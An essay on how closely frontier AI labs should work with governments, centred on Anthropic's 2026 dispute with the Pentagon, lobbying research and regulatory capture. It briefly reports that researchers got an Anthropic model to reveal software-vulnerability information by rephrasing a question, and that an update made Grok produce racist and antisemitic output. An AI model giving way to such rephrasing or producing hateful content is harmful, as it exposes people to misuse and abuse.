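# Should frontier AI labs work closely with governments or keep their distance?

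## The forms of contact between AI labs and governments

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general AI models. Governments buy and test these models, ask the labs for advice and write the rules the labs work under. Each lab therefore has to decide how closely to work with governments, and not all have made the same choice.

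Some people favour close engagement, in which a lab regularly sells to, tests with, advises or plans with a government and sets few conditions of its own. They expect this to give the lab some say over how officials use and govern AI. Others favour an arm's-length relationship, in which a lab deals with a government as it would with any other party, on published terms, and is ready to withdraw if those terms aren't met. They fear that a lab that needs officials' goodwill will slowly lose its own judgement. Under either approach, a lab has to deal with governments to some extent, because it must obey the laws of the countries where it sells.

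The argument gets muddled because "working with the government" covers very different activities. A lab can sell models to agencies, let officials test its models, help make policy, and comply with compulsory rules. These activities differ in what the lab hands over and how easily it can stop.

### Four channels

Selling to agencies is the channel that has lately caused the most trouble. The lab supplies a model, often in a special version, under its own contract or a partner's. Since March 2025, for instance, the American military has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers. That comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of War, and it is among the facts that neither side disputed. (The Department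 of War is the Department of Defense, which has used the new name since September 2025. "The Pentagon" means the same body.)

Labs normally attach a usage policy to a sale, with written rules on what customers may do with the model. A lab that sells a model for military work has limited control over it and loses most of its view of how it is used. According to the court, Anthropic's policy for this work is only a contractual limit, because the company cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the department uses Claude.

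In return, the lab gets revenue, though not always much. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply civilian agencies for a dollar each, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a February 2026 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. At that price, the lab is presumably seeking a foothold in government. It may also come to understand national security needs better, as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office expected when it announced contracts with four labs (CDAO, 2025).

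Ending an arrangement is harder than it looks on paper, because by then the model is built into other people's software and plans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company he runs, Anthropic would help it move to another provider and keep Claude available in the meantime. The Post's reporters still thought a switch could be costly for the military.

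In joint testing, a government body evaluates a lab's models under an agreement with the lab. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order by President Biden in 2023. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also had "Safety" in its original name.

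Under testing agreements, labs give governments access to their models. The first American agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, were to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced further agreements in May 2026, says that developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without them. In return, the lab gets feedback on possible safety improvements from testers who can work in classified settings.

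The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, and NIST describes product improvements from testing as voluntary, so a lab could probably withdraw without much legal difficulty. The government can also seek to change the terms, and CAISI has renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 announcement was mainly about safety research, but by 2026 the emphasis had shifted to national security and the state of international competition.

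Labs take part in policy by lobbying, advising officials, and making voluntary commitments, such as those that leading developers made to the Biden administration. They contribute expertise, money and sometimes their reputation, hoping that officials will listen to them and adopt rules they can accept. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in Washington over roughly a year, according to disclosures that the transparency group OpenSecrets compiled, and hired a former senior aide to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. This form of contact is the easiest to leave because no contract binds the lab, but it invites suspicion. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

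Under compulsory rules, a lab can avoid contact with the government only by leaving the market. In return for permission to trade, it supplies documents and notifications and sometimes changes its product. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, works this way. Governments also hold older powers that can make voluntary dealings compulsory. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Had he done so, Anthropic would have lost its freedom to walk away from the sale.

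### Anthropic in late 2024

A lab can work closely with a government in some ways and keep its distance in others. The clearest case is Anthropic in the last months of 2024, when it was moving closer to the American security services than its rivals had while restricting how those services could use its product.

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis firm and long-standing defence contractor, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud. The environment was accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to "secret". The companies intended the models to help analysts process large volumes of data, spot patterns and review documents, and to help officials make decisions quickly. Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's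 classified networks. The Post's report also describes Anthropic as the first major lab to make such a deal.

Five months earlier, Anthropic had set out the terms on which governments could use its models. It would let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to identify covert influence campaigns or to give early warning of military activity. Its prohibitions on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied to these agencies. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists criteria for selecting them, including their legal authorities, their willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight they are under. Suppliers rarely assess a state in this way, and some officials understandably came to resent it.

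Anthropic also worked closely with governments on testing. It had given UK AISI a new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release, and UK AISI shared its results with the American institute. So by the end of 2024 Anthropic was cooperating closely on testing and supplying models for sensitive government networks, but it kept some distance through the conditions it attached. Much of the argument about closeness treats how much contact a lab has and who sets the terms as one question, though they are separate.

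The terms also changed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Only the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare are described as having been there "at all times". Yet Anthropic's public page on exceptions, in a version dated March 2026, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its one example and says all the other restrictions remain. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the page was out of date or never meant to cover the military contracts. Either way, an outsider who relied on the published terms would have thought Anthropic worked less closely with the Pentagon than it did.

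### How the American ties grew

Anthropic's early work with the government went through other companies. Amazon had been building secure computing for the intelligence agencies since a 2013 partnership, and it invested billions in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. A person familiar with the relationship told the Post that this helped Anthropic get into classified systems. In June 2024 two Claude models became available in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence community, and Anthropic dates its support for the American military from that month. The Palantir partnership in November expanded the models' use in classified systems.

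In 2025 the Pentagon began contracting with several labs at once. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, and it has not promised to spend that much, so the labs may have earned much less than the combined $800 million.

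During the same period, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August, Anthropic reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to offer Claude to all three branches. Anthropic's limits on military use were in force both times. The government did not then treat those limits as a security problem, as the court emphasized.

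The scale of these arrangements grew on 9 December 2025, when the War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its whole workforce, which Google Cloud (2025) put at 3 million civilian and military personnel. The first model on the platform was Gemini, from Google, which had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, so in that respect the arrangement was less close than the Palantir deal a year before. But it reached far more people, and Hegseth told all of them to start using it immediately. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok came next, as Lopez reported for the Pentagon's news service in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

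Claude did not join them. When Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed GenAI.mil in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a term allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", with no further limits set by Anthropic. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The dispute ended in February 2026, when the government excluded Anthropic from federal work. The court has since ruled the exclusion unlawful.

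### Britain, France and China

The British government has preferred broad memoranda with individual labs. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, the same week it shifted its testing institute's focus from safety towards security. Meyer (2025) reported the two moves together in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. A memorandum with OpenAI followed that summer; it is voluntary and not legally binding, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. In December, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covered both scientific research and preparation for "transformative AI". The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes an additional research agreement that includes shared data and joint publications.

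These documents commit a lab to little, but they can lead to business. The technology department that handles the memoranda later picked Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's public website, and the company presented the work as building on its memorandum. This may simply be sensible for both sides, but it means that a lab advising a government on AI can soon become one of its contractors.

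France is closer to the American pattern, as the French lab Mistral supplies models to the armed forces under a framework agreement. In China, compulsory contact matters most. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, so Chinese labs have much less choice about how closely they deal with the government.

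### Policy, safety practice and reputation

Whether a lab was right to work closely with governments or keep its distance depends mainly on the consequences for policy, safety practice and the lab's reputation.

A lab's closeness to government, or its distance, affects policy only if it changes laws, contracts or official conduct. Meetings and memoranda are weak evidence of such a change, because a lab may have excellent access and change nothing, and a government may have its own reasons for doing what a lab asked. A lab's refusal to cooperate is also weak evidence, since a rival may supply what the lab would not.

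Safety practice means how labs build, test and release their models. The most readily available figures measure activity. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, which is a respectable amount of work for a small body. But the figure does not show whether any lab fixed, delayed or withheld a model as a result.

The effect on a lab's reputation is harder to assess, because its audiences want different things. Amodei's stand against the Pentagon won support from Anthropic's employees, according to the Post's report, and might help the company recruit idealistic engineers. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, accused him of having a "God-complex". Nearly everyone who has described these dealings in public had a stake in them, so labs' claims about their influence and departments' claims about their restraint should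 be checked equally carefully.

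## How access is meant to become influence

The case for close engagement depends on a chain of causes. Through regular contact with a lab, officials come to trust it and learn things they couldn't easily learn elsewhere. They then listen to the lab before making a decision, and they decide differently as a result. Only that last step is influence, so a lab can gain officials' trust and attention without changing what they decide.

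### Where the chain can break

Contact with government helps a lab only if it reaches the people who decide, or people they listen to. By early 2026 Anthropic had many admirers in the Pentagon. When Hegseth ordered the military to phase out Claude, staff and contractors were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). "Career IT people at DOD hate this move," one contractor said, and some users were slow to stop using it. But the order stood, and one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

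The lab must also know something that officials don't, and the officials must believe it. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was partly technical. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI* quotes him as saying that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A lab is well placed to give that kind of warning. But Amodei gave it during a contract dispute, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, responded publicly that "Anthropic is lying". Officials will tend to discount a technical claim from a supplier who is bargaining with them. Labs may also lack some of the knowledge this argument depends on. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cites a person familiar with the Pentagon's talks who said that the companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in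 some situations.

Access can influence a decision only while the question is still open. Anthropic had about as direct access to officials as a company could want. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reported that court-released emails between Amodei and Michael show them fighting over limits on the model, not over access. But officials had already told Axios that they would not budge on "all lawful use". If officials have settled the main point beforehand, a company can negotiate only the remaining terms.

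The official negotiating with a lab may not make the final decision either. Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth announced online that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Seven months later, Amodei met President Trump at the White House twice in a week, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of a BBC report. Few companies will ever get better access than that, but the following Monday the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The phase-out was nearly over by the time of the meetings, though, and the two men may have talked about other things.

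Finally, officials need a reason to change course and the freedom to do it. A dispute in June 2026 may show every step from access to influence happening within days. Roytburg (2026) recounted media reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to give out information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order.

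If those reports are right, Amazon's technical information changed a government decision, even though the company sells models that compete with Anthropic's and officials had some reason to be wary of it. One plausible difference from Anthropic's own case is that Amazon gave officials a reason to use a power they already had, while Anthropic was asking them to accept a limit on their power.

### What political scientists have found about lobbying

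Political scientists distinguish inside lobbying, where advocates deal directly with officials, from outside lobbying, where they try to influence officials through voters, the press or protest. A lab that works closely with a government is betting that inside lobbying will work.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The researchers worked with real lobbyists, who gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about proposals already under way. They then measured whether the legislators publicly supported those proposals.

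The most informative of the four took place in a southern state and covered 81 legislators and 16 bills to help veterans. A citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran briefed legislators in their offices, and a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to a different random group. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills without a briefing, 13.5% after a briefing from the advocate, and 26.7% after one from the staffer. The difference between the first two figures could easily be chance. The staffer had been partly lucky in the bills he was assigned, and his estimated effect fell to about 4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for that.

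So the same facts seem to have persuaded legislators when a member of their own staff presented them, but not when an advocate did. There was only one advocate and one staffer, so differences between the two men may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that a lab with a worrying finding might do better to pass it through a government's own testers, such as CAISI or UK AISI, than through the lab's own lobbyists.

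The other three experiments are weaker evidence. In two of them, a college's lobbyist emailed about 200 legislators in a northern state about money for higher education and asked them to tweet their support. In the last, the president of a trade association made a similar request to 96 legislators and did not contact another 100, who served as a comparison. Hardly anyone tweeted. In the first of the three, about three legislators tweeted for the programme they had received a research report on, and about six for the one they hadn't. In the last, nobody tweeted. An email also involves much less contact than a lab gets from working inside a department. And because the proposals already existed in all four experiments, Camp and colleagues could not test whether a lobbyist has more effect at the drafting stage, where supporters of engagement expect to do the most good.

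They also summarise two experiments with mixed results for insiders. Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, while calls from constituents may have persuaded some. The constituents' calls are the closest this research comes to testing outside pressure. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' aides could raise public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol. This supports the idea that relationships bring influence, though it has little to do with expertise.

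The largest study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 issues in Congress for up to four years each and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. The researchers chose the issues by asking lobbyists what they had most recently lobbied Congress about, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), so the sample wasn't limited to well-known issues.

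Money didn't predict the winner in most cases. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, attribute this largely to rich and poor groups being on the same side. Broad support didn't guarantee success either. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes a failed effort to repeal a 3% federal tax on phone services. Telecommunications companies hated the tax, and repeal looked popular enough for a junior member of Congress to build his reputation on it.

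Access does not guarantee influence. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, money doesn't buy victory but does secure a chance to compete for it, and defenders of existing policy usually have an easy time. PPI, another Washington think tank, points out that policy had changed on significantly more of the issues studied after four years than after two. That is more hopeful for a lab, because an insider who waits may be in position when an opportunity comes. But some of those changes would have happened without the insider, and some went against people who had waited just as long.

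It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier labs, because none of these researchers studied a supplier whose customer was also the official it hoped to persuade. A lab can withhold something the government wants, which most lobbyists can't, but a department can change its purchasing terms without persuading a legislature. Anthropic was defending limits already in its contracts, which is normally the easier position, yet a few officials were able to overturn them.

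Influence is also hard to measure. Legislators hear from staff, constituents, the media and each other, so researchers struggle to tell whether one piece of information affected a vote (Scholars Strategy Network, *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*). *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) observes that few studies connect lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures record who lobbied on what. Labs' claims that they shaped a policy from the inside deserve at least as much doubt as claims about the effects of lobbying.

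### Why supporters want labs inside anyway

A small chance of changing a very large decision may still be worth having, and supporters of close engagement have other reasons as well.

One argument is that governments need technical knowledge that only the labs have. The labs say they learn from the relationship too. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, said in a statement carried by FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* that the company had built Claude Gov by "understanding their operational needs and incorporating real-world feedback". Governments' need for technical knowledge is a good reason for joint testing and for advising officials, but a weaker reason for selling on the government's terms, since a lab can explain what its models do without supplying them for every purpose.

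Many supporters also believe that democracies should not fall behind their rivals. Hegseth wants the American military to adopt AI faster and more effectively than adversaries such as China. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that when the Pentagon hired four labs in July 2025, its chief AI officer, Doug Matty, said that using commercial products would "accelerate the use of advanced AI". *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* (WBHM) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it important for companies to work with the military as long as the military respects legal protections. Even Amodei, when he refused the Pentagon's terms, objected only to "a narrow set of cases" in which AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

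But this argument shows only that some capable lab should work with the military, not that every lab should or that any particular lab must accept whatever terms it is offered. The better the other suppliers are, the less a democracy loses when one lab refuses.

That leads to the claim that a cautious supplier is better than a careless one. Ramasamy used a version of it as a sales pitch when he promised officials "safe, reliable, and capable models". The alternative could be a lab like xAI, which, as Albon noted, received the same kind of contract as the other three labs shortly after an update led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and, in one instance, call itself "MechaHitler". By February 2026 one lab had told the Pentagon that it was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a source told Axios that the lab was xAI.

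This claim holds, though, only if the careful lab can remain careful after it sells to the government. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios. If every supplier has to accept the same terms, a careful one can differ only in how well it builds and tests the model. That difference may still matter a good deal for preventing accidents, but it matters less for preventing deliberate misuse.

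### The replacement argument in numbers

Much of this depends on the replacement argument, the claim that refusing a government changes little because a rival will supply the same thing. A simple calculation shows what must be true for the argument to hold.

Suppose that a lab must choose between staying in a government programme and leaving. By staying, it has a chance q of averting some harm H. Its product also adds a harm C, but a rival would supply a share r of that anyway, so the lab is responsible for only (1 − r)C of extra harm. D is whatever else it loses by staying, including its influence as an outsider. Staying pays if:

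qH > (1 − r)C + D

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the units here are invented. Let H be 100, C be 20 and D be 1.

| Situation | q | r | Gain from staying | Cost of staying | Does staying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival would supply nearly all of it | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| A rival would supply just over half | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5 | 9 | No |
| Easy to replace, so little bargaining power | 0.02 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | No |
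| Hard to replace, so more bargaining power | 0.10 | 0.6 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| The rival would do more harm than the lab | 0.05 | 1.1 | 5 | −1 | Yes |

If q is 0.05, the answer changes when r is 0.8. That 5% chance of success is roughly what a lab gets if each of the four steps from contact to a changed decision works a little less than half the time.

The middle rows show a problem that people who use the replacement argument tend to overlook. They claim both that the lab is easy to replace and that it will have influence if it stays, but an official who can easily find another supplier has less reason to listen to this one. If q falls as r rises, staying achieves least in the same cases where refusal would change least.

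The cautious-supplier argument avoids this problem. If the rival would do more harm than the lab, r is above 1 and the lab prevents harm just by being the supplier. In the last row, staying would be worthwhile even if the lab had no influence. The argument then depends on whether the rival would do more harm under the same contract.

D deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the first row, staying no longer has an advantage once D reaches 3. A lab gives up something by staying if it could have rallied the public or if its refusal would have encouraged others to refuse. Yan's finding about constituents' calls is weak evidence that outside pressure can work.

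There are also objections to the calculation itself. If four labs each reason that another will supply the government, all four will supply it, even though a joint refusal might have held. And some people think a lab is responsible for what its own model does, even if another lab would have stepped in. In the example, they would put the downside of staying at 21 whatever the value of r.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

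The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best available test of how replaceable a frontier lab is. On paper, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic almost immediately. The other three labs had held Pentagon contracts since July 2025, and in the week of the break xAI became the second company cleared for classified settings. On the morning of 27 February 2026, Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines, WBHM reported. That evening, after Hegseth had excluded Anthropic, the Pentagon "quickly moved on to OpenAI", according to Axios, and OpenAI had an agreement within hours. Whether its terms protected the same red lines is disputed.

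Replacing the software took much longer. Claude had been the only model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official had conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Grok was already cleared, but sources doubted that it was an equivalent substitute, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the U.S. military kept using Claude in the war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products.

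Replacing Claude was difficult partly because of paperwork and partly because people had built on the model. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, depended on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Smaller firms moved faster, and within about a week ten defence companies backed by one investor were replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

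On 15 June the department claimed to have moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic, Roytburg reported. On 10 September Michael said that the figure for classified systems was about 90% and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The two figures cover different things, so they don't show a trend. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was a little over seven months after the order and about five weeks past Hegseth's deadline, but well ahead of Saunders's estimate.

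All of those figures come from the department, and other accounts are hard to reconcile with them. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and for operations against Iran (republished in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Several described it as part of Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that these systems "are not just plug and play". In November, Michael made a narrower claim when asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, answering "Not for sort of war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

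It is also unclear whether the substitutes are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so this isn't really a comparison between models.

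In the calculation above, r was probably low for classified work in March and may have been close to 1 by October, at least for everyday tasks. A count of workflows is a poor measure of harm, though. An analyst now searches a dataset with ChatGPT, but this does not show that anyone has supplied a model for the two uses that Anthropic refused.

Being hard to replace didn't give Anthropic much influence either. The Pentagon depended on Claude during a war, and its leaders still chose months of disruption over accepting two restrictions. Michael concluded that relying on a single model, from any company, had been a mistake, and the department now wants several suppliers at once. Labs that join on those terms will be easier to replace than Anthropic was, and will probably have less bargaining power.

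## How closeness can cost a lab its independence

A lab that the Pentagon can easily replace has little bargaining power, and even less if it can't afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. People who favour distance expect closeness to change a lab slowly, as each year of joint work makes the government harder to refuse, until eventually the lab may stop considering refusal.

### The rising cost of refusal

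Financial dependence is the easiest kind to measure. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026) compares the share of revenue that suppliers get from government. Lockheed Martin gets 92.5%, Palantir 53.7%, and Boeing 35.8%, counting only its defence work. The paper puts OpenAI at 5% and Anthropic at 2%. Lockheed would barely survive if governments stopped buying, while OpenAI would lose only a small part of its revenue.

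So neither lab depended on government money in early 2026, and the worry is that they will come to. Lockheed took about 50 years to become so reliant on the state, and Dubach expects AI labs to do it faster. One reason he gives is that the Pentagon's AI budget rose sevenfold in a year, from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion, but the second figure is a budget request that also covers autonomous systems, so the two aren't comparable. And Palantir, his main example of what the labs will become, has lately grown less dependent on the government, whose share of its revenue peaked at 58.2% in 2021 and then fell as commercial sales grew. A lab could likewise sell more to the government every year and still need it less, if its commercial sales grew faster.

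Security clearances may limit a lab's independence more than money does. A clearance takes 243 days on average, according to Dubach, and a lab that wants classified work also needs separate facilities and a separate hiring process. Once it has paid for all that, it has employees whose jobs exist only because of the relationship. OpenAI has advertised for defence account managers with Top Secret clearances and revenue targets above $2 million a year. It also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, to its board. These people can change the lab without doing anything improper, because more of those deciding how to answer a difficult government request will have a reason to say yes.

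The Pentagon says it replaced Claude in a little over seven months, so Dubach overstates the difficulty when he says that switching suppliers becomes almost prohibitively expensive once a product is inside classified systems. That kind of dependence also limits the customer's freedom, not just the supplier's.

Finally, a lab can lose independence because it needs official favour, and earning only a small share of its revenue from government offers little protection. A government can punish a supplier in ways that no ordinary customer can. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but when the company refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also gave the company a label that, according to Dubach, no American company had ever received, and other labs presumably noticed how the government had treated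 it.

### Capture in both directions

The usual fear about regulatory capture is that labs will end up controlling their regulators. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this idea in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit.

Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often better for the industry than a subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because they can't vote on each one and have to leave the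 details to representatives.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways made longer journeys and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two results suggest that farmers and railways influenced the limits. But a state that was simply protecting its roads would also have set looser limits where the roads were better. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary praises it but says that Stigler's most famous line is overstated. Stigler didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

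Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the leading labs will ask for strict licensing that smaller rivals can't afford. When Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), most feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors.

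The interviews took place in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
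|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping how the press covers AI | 7 |

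These counts show how many interviews raised each channel, not how much influence passed through it, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The study also covers a time when the United States had no general-purpose AI rules in force, and most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American policy. Wei and colleagues warn against using the word "capture" too early. Their definition requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public, so helping officials write a good rule doesn't count.

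Still, the interviews help explain how closeness could lead to capture without any corruption. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. The staffer compared debating the companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is an especially difficult case because it changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources.

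Newer research has looked for capture in documents. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. One of their examples is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Two of the experts in the earlier interviews also mentioned him, and Wei and colleagues report that he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some of the AI Act's requirements.

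Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their list is also so broad that it includes disputed readings of copyright law, which a company can adopt without meeting an official. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what to look for than as evidence that closeness causes capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law than those from businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

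That result is somewhat reassuring, but anyone can submit a public comment, so closeness matters least in this channel. Private meetings leave no comparable public record. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that is also true for AI, businesses must be getting their influence from something other than the evidence they cite.

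Capture can also run the other way, with the state shaping the labs. Stigler wrote that politics brings "powerful outsiders to the industry's councils", and that an industry may find itself "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" is a plausible example. An agency that wants to impose a rule on an industry normally has to publish it and consider the public's comments, but a department can get a similar result through a contract term that outsiders may never see.

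### How Google and OpenAI dropped their pledges

In 2018 Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI project, after a staff protest. It then published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it deleted that list, as Dubach recounts. By December its Gemini model was on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

OpenAI had already removed the ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024. It won a Pentagon contract in June 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to supply the military's classified network.

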